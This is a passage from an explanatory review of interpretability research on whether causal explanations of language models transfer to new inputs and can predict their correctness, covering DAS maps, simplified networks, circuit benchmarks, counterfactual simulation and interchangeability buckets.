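| City: continent | 69.2% | 64.9% | 92.1% | 86.6% |
| City: country | 65.6% | 70.7% | 82.7% | 70.5% |
| City: language | 51.7% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 90.3% |
| Laureate: gender | 78.0% | 73.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Laureate: country of birth | 28.0% | 72.8% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
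| Laureate: year of award | 4.0% | 27.4% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| Object: color | 19.8% | 61.5% | 87.0% | 83.1% |

For country of birth, patching worked on 72.8% of prompts about familiar laureates in new templates, but on only 28.0% about new laureates. A plausible reason is that the map had partly learned to recognize individual people. Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes for each fact. The probe for year of birth was 100% accurate for familiar laureates in a new template, but only 1% accurate for new laureates. Each activation vector has 4,096 numbers and the fitting data had only about 300 laureates, so a linear function can easily distinguish the laureates and assign the right year to each. For gender, where the map transferred, the probe was right for 93% of new laureates.

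New templates are not always the easier test, since the map for a city's language did much worse on them than on new cities. The tables cover only these two kinds of new input, so they don't show how far any of the scores fell from those on the fitting data.

A map can also transfer well but pick out the wrong thing. Ordinary DAS could change the past tense of new verbs 92% of the time, but the same patch left the verbs' other properties unchanged only 12% of the time. It had apparently found directions that identify the verb as a whole. Someone who tested only the past tense would have concluded that the explanation held on new verbs.

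Whether a map works on new names also depends on the layer. For a city's country, maps fitted in early layers failed on new cities, and patches changed the country fairly reliably only from about layer 8 onward. In the early layers, the model has probably not yet retrieved the facts associated with a name, so a map fitted there can only learn each name separately.

### Simplified models of brackets and code

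Many interpretability methods simplify a network and then study the simpler version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simpler version still behaves like the original on new inputs.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The network has to predict which bracket closes next. It uses attention, which determines how much each earlier symbol contributes to a prediction. The network computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. To simplify the second layer, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the few directions along which these varied most.

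With four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate. This is clear evidence against the simplification as an explanation. The researchers' analysis suggests that the strongest directions capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but leave out finer distinctions that the network needs for unfamiliar sequences.

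Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how well the network handles deep nesting. It kept the original keys and queries but gave all the attention to the best match. It agreed with the original network on new patterns. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original's accuracy fell to about 75%, and the simplified network did slightly better.

The researchers found similar gaps in a four-layer network trained on Java code. They looked only at characters that the original network predicted correctly, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy such words, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.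 But they saw no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code written by people offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

Friedman and colleagues think that collecting keys and queries from a wider range of inputs might close some of these gaps. It might not close them all, because a feature that matters a great deal for new inputs can still account for little of the variation in the keys and queries.

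### Circuits on new names

Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it and measuring how much of the behavior remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to this procedure often produce significantly different scores. Its case studies include GPT-2 small's circuit for IOI, the task with Mary and John.

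The central finding of this work is that the method of measurement can change a circuit's score even when the prompts stay the same. A lower score on new prompts is therefore informative only if the researchers measured the old and new prompts in the same way. Joshi and colleagues, however, cite the work as evidence that circuits are brittle under distribution shift.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a shared benchmark with a fixed procedure. Each prompt comes with a second prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. For a circuit C in a network N, the score is

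f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer for the original prompt over the right answer for the second one, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full network, −4 for ∅ and 3 for the circuit, then f = 7/8. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes and averages its distance from 1. A perfect method would score 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

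The benchmark's private test set for IOI uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the private sets from a competition based on the benchmark. The lowest distances on IOI were 0.02 for GPT-2 small, 0.01 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 0.03 for Google's Gemma 2 and 0.01 for Llama 3.1. The published tables don't show these alongside scores for familiar names, but with distances this close to zero, performance can't have dropped much.

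This is consistent with the failures on new laureates, because a circuit specifies which components matter but not how their activations represent a particular name. The same components can handle every name even if a map fitted to a few hundred names fails on a new one.

Circuits are less stable in other respects. One team in the competition noticed that some connections help the model on some samples of a task and hurt it on others. The team resampled the training data, removed connections whose effects changed sign, and got some of the best scores in the competition. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, its circuits did worse than those from a simpler method, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09. That task had only 110 training examples, but this can't be the whole reason, since the same procedure reached 0.07 in Gemma 2 with the same data.

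The choice of second prompt also affects comparisons between circuits. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the second prompt is an IOI sentence with one name swapped for a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the correct name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the correct name. Two studies could therefore find different circuits for the same sentences even though the model's mechanism is the same.

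### New answer letters

The benchmark also covers alignment maps. In one task, the prompt contains a statement that a box is brown, followed by a question about the box's color and four colors labeled A to D. Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm that first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

The experiment uses pairs of prompts in which the right answer differs in both position and letter, so that the effects of the two can be told apart. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base prompt, whose letters are A, B, C and D, and third in the source prompt, whose letters are E, Z, F and L. If we patch the position from the source prompt into the base prompt, the algorithm outputs C, the base prompt's third letter. If we patch in the letter instead, it outputs F. In the best layer, DAS maps for the position reached an IIA of 93% in Gemma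 2, 91% in Llama 3.1 and 100% in Qwen 2.5.

Replacing A to D with random letters lowers Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 52% and Gemma's from 100% to 70%, but Llama's only from 92% to 90%. The benchmark discards any pair in which the model gets either prompt wrong, so the explanation's perfect score for Qwen leaves out about half of the prompts with random letters. This filter keeps the model's mistakes from counting against the explanation, but it also means the score doesn't measure whether Qwen still finds the right position when it gives the wrong letter.

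For facts about cities, the competition produced higher scores than ordinary DAS. Averaged over layers in Llama 3.1, the best results rose from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. Both winning methods add non-linear functions to DAS. Because non-linear maps can fit so much, Arad and colleagues call for more controls. One method uses its extra network only while fitting the map, which should limit how much that network can compute during the test. The averages don't separate familiar cities from new ones, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold in the kind of test Huang and colleagues ran.

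### From addition to months

A change of task is a larger shift than a change of name or wording. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama 3.1 8B does ordinary sums and answers questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "what month is six months after August?" When the period to add is no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answers 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

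A language model could work out that six months after August is February in at least two ways. It could move six steps around a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The first algorithm looks natural because earlier research had found that language models represent months in a circle, but both algorithms give the same answer to every question about months.

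To test whether the model moves around a circle of months or adds first, the researchers patched activations from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. If the model moves around a circle, the patch from "six months after August" carries the month February but not the number 14. If it adds first, it should answer 14, the sum of 8 and 6. In over 60% of cases the model gave the sum that addition predicts, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Patches from questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though the answer to both questions is March.

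The extra 100 is a small failure of transfer, because the algorithm predicts 14 but the model sometimes answers 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit in questions about months, because the sums are always small. If so, the patch would leave that digit undetermined.

Patching in the other direction also worked. When activations from 6 + 8 were patched into a question about months, the model answered February. The patches succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months the success rate was comparable to the model's accuracy without patching.

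This is good evidence that the tasks share a mechanism, but it isn't a pure test of a frozen map, because the researchers had run DAS separately on every task and each patch covered both the directions for addition and those for the other task. For weekdays, they also had to choose which day counts as number 1, based on other experiments with the same model.

A further experiment relied more heavily on addition. The researchers trained linear probes on sums to find planes in which each sum n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, for periods T such as 2, 5 and 10. With T = 10, for example, the sums 4 and 14 have the same angle, but several periods together identify the number. The researchers then gave the model questions about months, weekdays or hours and moved its activations to the angles for a different sum. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, which is at 252° when T = 10. Moving the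 activations to 216°, the angle for 6, and doing the same for the other periods should change the answer from July to June. Across the tasks, the model's answers shifted towards the predicted ones.

The probes came from addition, but the researchers chose which periods to use for each task by checking their overlap with that task's DAS directions. They also had to multiply the distance from the center of each circle by ten to get a strong effect. Ordinary inputs don't produce such large values, so this experiment is better evidence for shared features across the tasks than for an exact match with the algorithm.

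The shared mechanism is small. The paper identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer, that help compute the sum in all the tasks.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also tests DAS maps across different types of problem. "Mental space" is a term from linguistics for a context, such as a belief or a story, in which different things can be true. The paper treats transfer between types as evidence that a map isn't just an overfitted direction. It also compares each map with random directions and with a baseline for a patch's effect without any learned mechanism, and counts only the improvement over that baseline. These controls matter because a high score on a new task is weak evidence for a map if almost any patch would change the answer. The paper connects its result to a 2024 finding by Merullo and colleagues that models reuse components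 across tasks that look different.

### Why the results differ

The price-tag map in Alpaca lost at most three points on changed prompts, while simplified networks failed on new bracket patterns that the original network handled almost perfectly. Much of this difference comes from the methods. A DAS patch changes only some directions in the activations, so anything the explanation omits continues to work. Friedman and colleagues made their simplified networks by removing everything outside the chosen directions. If they removed something that matters only for unfamiliar inputs, the simplified network fails on those inputs, whereas a patch may still succeed.

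The results for Alpaca and for facts about laureates are harder to compare. The Alpaca task is only to say whether a price is within a range, so a patch that also changed unrelated information would mostly go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues check for such side effects. Without that check, the map that changed the past tense of 92% of new verbs would look about as robust as the one in Alpaca.

Differences in method can't fully explain these results, because the same procedure transferred for a laureate's gender and failed for a laureate's country of birth. Gender has few possible values, which makes success by chance more likely and gives the map many examples of each value. But a city's country also has many possible values, and the map for it transferred fairly well. Another difference is that Huang and colleagues patched layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for laureates. In the city experiment,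 maps for the country began to work on new cities only at about layer 8. The poor result for laureates may therefore be due to the choice of layer, although the researchers may have chosen layer 7 because later layers did no better.

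## Can an explanation predict whether a model will be right on unfamiliar inputs?

The transfer tests on price tags and cities averaged results over many new inputs for which the researchers already knew the right answers. Someone using a language model often has one new input and no answer to check against. An explanation would be more useful if it could help this person decide whether to trust the model's answer.

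In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use causal abstraction to predict whether a model will answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. They assume that a model that regularly solves a task has a systematic mechanism for it, and that researchers can find this mechanism using inputs the model answers correctly. If the mechanism also runs on a new input, the model will probably get that one right too. For example, whether a price lies within a range doesn't depend on the currency. A model that compares the numbers should still be right when a lira sign replaces the dollar sign, unless the unfamiliar sign disrupts the comparison.

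### Counterfactual simulation

The main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an algorithm and a map fitted by DAS. The researchers fit the map only on inputs that the model answers correctly, which they call the verified set. In the simplest case, the input determines a variable V and V determines the answer, as when a city determines a country and the model then names the country. To score a new input, one takes these steps:

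1. Run the model on the new input, and record its answer and the activations that represent V.
2. Draw k inputs from the verified set.
3. Run the model on each of these, but replace the activations for V with those from the new input.
4. Count how often the model repeats the answer it gave to the new input.

The score is the share of runs in which the original answer stays the same. A high score predicts that the answer is right. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the new input.

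The swaps estimate how strongly V determines the answer Y when everything else varies. If B stands for the rest of the activations at that location, then

P(Y | V) = Σ_B P(Y | V, B) P(B | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

The last expression is an average over B. Because B comes from a verified input drawn independently of the new one, a plain average over the k runs estimates it:

P(Y = y | V = v) ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ P(Y = y | V = v, B = bⱼ)

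Here y is the model's original answer, v is the value of V on the new input, and bⱼ is the background from the j-th verified input. If we record only whether the model answers y, each term is 0 or 1, and the average is the share from step 4.

Some variables don't contain the answer itself. In the task with Mary and John, for example, one variable holds a position, so the expected answer after a swap is the name at that position in the verified text. If an algorithm has several variables, Huang and colleagues test each one separately.

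Here is an invented example with six cities and k = 10.

| City | Model's answer | Correct? | Runs in which the answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | France | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| Osaka | Japan | Yes | 8 of 10 |
| Cusco | Peru | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| Basel | Germany | No | 6 of 10 |
| Tartu | Latvia | No | 3 of 10 |
| Gondar | Kenya | No | 1 of 10 |

The researchers use the AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the required score falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer.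 The right answer scores higher in every pair except Cusco and Basel, so the AUC-ROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation is slow because every new input requires k extra runs. Value probing avoids these runs by training a linear classifier on the verified set to read the value of V from its activations. The score is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. For a new city, the score is 0.95 if the classifier gives France 95%, and 0.40 if it gives France 40% and Spain 35%.

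An ordinary correctness probe is trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Value probing and counterfactual simulation don't need wrong answers, which helps when the model rarely makes mistakes. But a linear classifier can assign very high confidence to activations unlike any it was trained on, so a high value-probing score on an unfamiliar input may be misleading.

### Five tasks and ten changes

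Huang and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using two changes for each of five tasks:

- For the price-range task, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign or added typos.
- For the task with Mary and John, they replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, or turned the sentence into a story followed by a question.
- For naming a city's country, with cities from the RAVEL benchmark, they translated the template or changed the example cities in the prompt.
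- For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they relabeled the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A".
- In the last task, the model has to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from. They used longer passages or rephrased the question.

The researchers deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate, then built test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Two kinds of baseline came from earlier work. Confidence scores use the probability the model gives its own output. Correctness probes use activations chosen without causal analysis, such as those at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt.

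The table shows the AUC-ROC for one change from each task. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

| Change | Model's accuracy, before → after | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: translated template | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
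| MMLU: distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Averaged over all ten, it scored about 0.862, compared with 0.723 for the best single baseline, a confidence score. The reported average gain of 13.84% over earlier baselines is in percentage points.

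The advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs, where counterfactual simulation averaged 0.90 over the five tasks and the last-token probe averaged 0.88. On the changed inputs, the probe's average fell to 0.71.

Another experiment with cities varied how much the inputs changed. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country, then asked about a city elsewhere. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam, but only 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.93 with the Vietnam examples to 0.74 with the Suriname examples, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

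### Where the gain comes from

Part of the gain comes from knowing which activations to probe. An ordinary correctness probe trained on the activations that represent V averaged 0.78 on the changed inputs, compared with 0.71 for the probe at the last token. The whole difference comes from the tasks involving prices, names and cities. In the other two tasks, DAS had located V at the last token, so the two probes used nearly the same information.

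Counterfactual simulation added another eight points. Value probing averaged only 0.75, so reading the variable was a poor substitute for intervening on it in these experiments.

On familiar inputs, locations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this was no longer true when IIA was close to 1. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on changed inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

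### What a successful prediction says about the explanation

In the invented example, the model gives the wrong country for Basel, but the answer stays the same under most swaps. This can happen if the model clearly represents the wrong country. Counterfactual simulation can detect an unclear value of V, or an answer that doesn't follow from V, but it can't detect a clear and consistent mistake about V.

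This limitation matters most for tasks that require knowledge. The algorithm for MMLU stores the position of the chosen option and then produces its label. It doesn't describe how the model answers a question about international law or abstract algebra, so it gives no direct way to check whether the chosen option is right. In the table above, counterfactual simulation beat confidence by only four points on MMLU.

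Cusco shows the opposite problem, because the model is right but its answer stays the same in only four of ten swaps. The model may have identified the country another way, such as from a phrase in the prompt that the algorithm ignores. In that case, the explanation is incomplete, as the low score suggests, but it would be wrong to predict an error from that score.

A slightly wrong algorithm can also predict well. Huang and colleagues noticed that when a price is below the lower limit, the model may answer no without checking the upper limit. The algorithm still gives the right answer for such a price, but it describes a comparison that the model may not have made.

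The method also requires researchers to know an algorithm for the task. If that algorithm is complete, they may not need a prediction. For example, anyone who can extract the three prices from a prompt can compare them directly and see whether the model is right. The method is more useful when the algorithm covers only part of the task. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge is often enough, and suggest using the scores to find the benchmark questions that most need a human check.

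In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues take these results as evidence that finding causal variables with linear maps can help predict a model's behavior. They think, roughly, that a model succeeds when it matches a new input to an algorithmic template it already has.

The results also fit a simpler account. Any direction with a strong effect on the answer may carry a clearer signal when the model is likely to be right, whatever algorithm produced it. In that case, counterfactual simulation would be a better measure of confidence, but not a test of the algorithm. The algorithms came from earlier research, and the experiments didn't compare their predictions with those of rival algorithms. Such a comparison would help to distinguish the two accounts.

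The balanced test sets also make the predictions look more useful than they might be in practice. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In a balanced test set, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. But if the model is right 96% of the time, as it was on the longer Harry Potter passages, only about 14% of flagged answers are wrong. That is more than three times the overall error rate, which may justify checking the flagged answers, but most warnings would be false alarms.

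### A harder test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used both methods to predict whether models had judged their own programs correctly. Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote solutions to programming problems, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each solution was correct. They were poor judges, with a balanced accuracy between 57% and 74%. This measure gives equal weight to correct and incorrect programs.

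The explanation had one variable, the verdict, which DAS located in six directions of the activations. The researchers fitted each predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on different problems in the other two languages. The table compares the average AUC-ROC in the language used for fitting with the average in a new language.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same → new language | gpt-oss, same → new language |
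|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Correctness probe | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.77 → 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a 95% interval of ±0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

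The predictors did worse when the benchmark changed. When the researchers fitted them for Qwen3-Coder on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, counterfactual simulation scored 0.45 and value probing 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers fitted them on the practical tasks and tested them on the puzzles, the scores were 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence scored 0.67 without any training examples.

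The learned directions did matter for Qwen3-Coder. On new languages, they scored between 0.70 and 0.75, while random sets of six directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61. But intervening on the learned directions was no better than reading them with a probe, unlike in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. This may be because the only variable here is the verdict itself, so a swap has little further computation to test.

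The gpt-oss results show that an explanation can have a high IIA and still be of little use for prediction. In layers 17 to 21, swaps produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time (an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95), but value probing scored 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than with random directions. In layers 11 and 13, value probing scored 0.56 to 0.68, although IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64. If a direction carries wrong verdicts as strongly as right ones, swaps along it will reliably change the model's verdict, but its value will not help predict whether that verdict is right.

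Even with Qwen3-Coder, where the causal methods succeeded, they only weakly predicted whether the model's verdict on an individual program was right. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts on solutions to the same problem, the AUC-ROC under a change of language was only about 0.62 for every trained method. The causal methods had done better mainly because they recognized problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. This helps in deciding what to test, but it doesn't show whether a mechanism ran correctly on a particular program.

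Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. When the language changed, the causal methods did no better at this than the best non-causal method.

### Do the features have to be causal?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Their results support the weaker claim that such features are often better predictors. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, in small transformers trained to recognize balanced brackets, tools that observe the network without intervening could predict its behavior on inputs unlike its training data.

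A predictor of correctness can work across different models even if the features it uses have little effect on either model's output. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that information about correctness transferred between language models. Predictions based on it beat always guessing the more common outcome in 78 of 91 pairs, but the gain was only 3.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the directions that carried this information, only 1.5% of the models' predictions changed. They note that the removal may have been imprecise.

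Other researchers use a network's internal structure to predict its performance on a whole set of inputs. *Inside-Out* derives two measures from circuits in image-recognition models, one for choosing a model before deployment and one for monitoring it afterward. Neither needs labeled examples from the new setting. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports three case studies in which the stability of a model's circuits helped predict how it generalizes. These methods don't require a high-level algorithm with named variables, so their success wouldn't show that any particular algorithm explains the model.

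Explanations in words have done less well in a related test. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, researchers at Anthropic report negative results from giving the outputs of interpretability tools to an AI agent that had to predict the outcomes of counterfactual experiments. The outputs usually contained descriptions of both the relevant feature of a conversation and the model's behavior, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. The researchers note that anyone who can sample from the model could run the experiment instead, so the test is only a proxy for situations where that isn't possible.

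### Predicting whether a correct answer is robust

A model can be right on a new input by luck or through a shortcut, so predicting correctness doesn't fully test whether its mechanism is general. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that addresses generality more directly. Participants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. For example, a geometry problem might keep the same structure but give the triangle different side lengths.

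The organizers tested two simple baselines on a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. A probe on the activations at the last input token was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied by 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate. Neither method looks for the variables of an algorithm.

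The competition's problems come with short programs that solve them step by step, which the organizers use to generate new versions of the problems. Such a program could also serve as a candidate algorithm for counterfactual simulation. But it describes one valid solution, and the model may have used another.

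## Can one tell which inputs an explanation covers?

An IIA of 78% does not show whether an explanation fails at random or only on one kind of input. If it fails only on one kind, anyone who could recognize that kind could rely on the explanation for all other inputs. One could then state when the explanation holds, which is the sort of condition a commenter on the LessWrong puzzle asked for.

### Sets of interchangeable inputs

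*Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a way to find such conditions. The researchers keep only inputs that the network answers correctly. For each pair of inputs, they patch every variable of the algorithm from the first input into the second and from the second into the first. The pair is consistent if the network does what the algorithm predicts each time. They then draw an interchangeability graph, in which each input is a point and a line joins every consistent pair.

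If the explanation is exact on a set of inputs, a line joins every pair in the set. Mathematicians call such a set a clique, so the search for the inputs that an explanation covers becomes a search for the largest clique. (A swap that takes two variables from two different sources involves three inputs, so a graph of pairs doesn't test it.)

Geiger and colleagues searched for cliques in 2021, in graphs of 1,000 examples from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But a small share of failed pairs can exclude many inputs from an exact clique. Suppose an explanation is right about 100 inputs, except that 1% of the pairs fail at random. About 50 of the 4,950 pairs then fail, and an exact clique must leave out at least one input from each of them, so the largest one would typically contain only about 73 inputs.

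The newer method therefore accepts any set in which lines join at least 98% of the pairs. Finding the largest such set would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. It keeps adding whichever input leaves the highest share of joined pairs, and stops when any addition would bring the share below 98%. The largest set it finds becomes a bucket, and the search can then continue among the remaining inputs.

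The 98% is an average over all pairs of inputs in the bucket. A bucket of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so 2% of them is 99 pairs, which is also the number of pairs each input belongs to. A bucket could therefore average 98% and still contain an input that fails with all the others.

Finally, the researchers train a classifier to predict an unseen input's bucket without running any swaps. The classifier uses either properties that a person has labeled or features from a sparse autoencoder.

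### A logic task

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to answer questions about rows of six symbols. Let o1 be true if the third and fifth symbols differ, o2 if the first and sixth differ, and o3 if the second and fourth are the same. The right answer is (o1 AND o2) OR o3, and the model gives it 99.7% of the time.

They deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable is the answer. DAS found a near-perfect match at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and a partial match at an earlier position, with an IIA of about 0.78. The main bucket for the earlier position contained mostly inputs on which o1 AND o2 is false. On these inputs the answer equals o3, so a location that holds only o3 appears to hold the answer.

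We can check whether this would account for the score. We write o4 for o1 AND o2, and suppose that the location holds exactly o3. After a swap, the network computes o4 of the base OR o3 of the source. The algorithm instead predicts the source's answer, which is o4 of the source OR o3 of the source. If o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, independently of one another, there are four types of input.

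| Type | o4 | o3 | Share of inputs | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | false | 37.5% | A, B |
| B | false | true | 37.5% | A, B, D |
| C | true | false | 12.5% | C, D |
| D | true | true | 12.5% | B, C, D |

The largest clique consists of types A and B, the 75% of inputs on which o4 is false. The IIA averaged over all swaps would be 81%, close to the measured 78%.

Types C and D form another clique, and the researchers found a second bucket with a high IIA where o4 is true. But the right answer to every input in that bucket is "true", so the algorithm predicts "true" after every swap, and the network would pass these tests even if the swaps changed nothing.

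The split between the buckets suggested dividing the answer into o4 and o3. The researchers added o4 to the algorithm and ran DAS again. DAS located o4 almost perfectly at one position and partially at another. Bucketing the partial match gave a set of inputs on which o1 was always false, so they added o1 next. In two rounds they went from a single variable to the formula (o1 AND o2) OR o3. They conclude that the network uses this formula rather than the equivalent (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3). Classifiers based on the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 could predict the buckets of unseen inputs, and so could classifiers based on autoencoder features. The two kinds of classifier mostly agreed.

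### Positions in a list and languages of cities

The next experiment used a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Each prompt lists ten people who fill containers with liquids, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks who filled one of the containers. The model answers correctly over 98% of the time. The proposed explanation is that the model finds the position of that container in the list and then looks up the person at that position. Earlier research found that this explanation works well near the start and end of the list but poorly in the middle.

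The researchers built a graph from 512 prompts by patching all activations at the last position in layer 15. Lines joined only 24% of the pairs of prompts. The main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three people and the last one, so the method recovered the earlier finding without anyone comparing the positions by hand. A random graph with the same number of points and lines would rarely contain a clique of more than eight prompts, so a much larger bucket must reflect some real structure.

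On unseen prompts, a classifier that used only the position selected a set with an IIA of 90%, in which 81% of the pairs were consistent. A classifier based on autoencoder features selected a set with an IIA of 98%, in which 97% of the pairs were consistent. These figures measure how well the explanation works on the prompts that each classifier selects, and a classifier can raise them by selecting fewer prompts. The position classifier selects about 40% of prompts if the questions cover all ten positions equally.

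The third experiment concerned how Llama 3.1 8B represents a city's language, with prompts such as "People in Paris speak". The map came from the version of DAS that is also meant to leave other facts unchanged. Its IIA was 14.3% on held-out data, and lines joined about 10% of the pairs. One bucket contained mostly English-speaking cities and another mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. A classifier based on autoencoder features assigned unseen inputs to these buckets with 90% accuracy.

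These results don't establish that the explanation covers English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. When the two cities in a swap are both English-speaking or both Spanish-speaking, the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the same, so a map that had found nothing would pass. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking and 10% Spanish-speaking, such pairs alone would account for 10% of all pairs. The researchers conclude that the map separates a few large groups of cities and doesn't represent language in general. The classifier's 90% accuracy therefore shows that it can recognize these groups, but not that it can recognize where the explanation works.

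The bucket in the list experiment is better evidence because it spans four positions. Many swaps within it should change the answer, and nearly all of them change it as the algorithm predicts.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Inputs that one algorithm doesn't cover may fit another. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* builds explanations that use several algorithms, each for part of the inputs. Its first example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS can find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, several algorithms fit partially, and the one that adds the first two numbers before the third fits better than those that start with another pair. The researchers infer that in these layers the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

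The method divides the 1,000 possible inputs among the algorithms. It first scores each pair of inputs 0, 0.5 or 1 under each algorithm, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed. It then finds the largest group of inputs on which any algorithm reaches a chosen minimum IIA, assigns the group to that algorithm, and repeats the search with the remaining inputs. Each algorithm keeps its original map.

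Any inputs left at the end go to a trivial algorithm that computes the total in one step and copies it to the output. This algorithm is perfectly accurate in every layer but doesn't show how the network computes the total. The researchers therefore measure the strength of an explanation by its coverage, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm.

Coverage depends on the required accuracy. In a second task, the model had to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). With a required IIA of 100%, individual algorithms covered at most about half of the expressions. Combining an algorithm that stores X with one that stores X after any negation raised coverage to 75%, and another combination reached 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, each algorithm covered all the expressions on its own, so combining them did not increase coverage.

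The required accuracy applies only to swaps within a group. If one algorithm covers 50% of the inputs and another covers 25%, swaps within the two groups make up only 31% of all swaps. The procedure also chooses each group using the same swaps that determine its score. This is less of a problem when researchers can test all 64 or 1,000 inputs, as they did here. But the procedure produces a list of inputs for each algorithm, which doesn't show which algorithm covers an input outside the lists.

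### When the boundary is fitted to data

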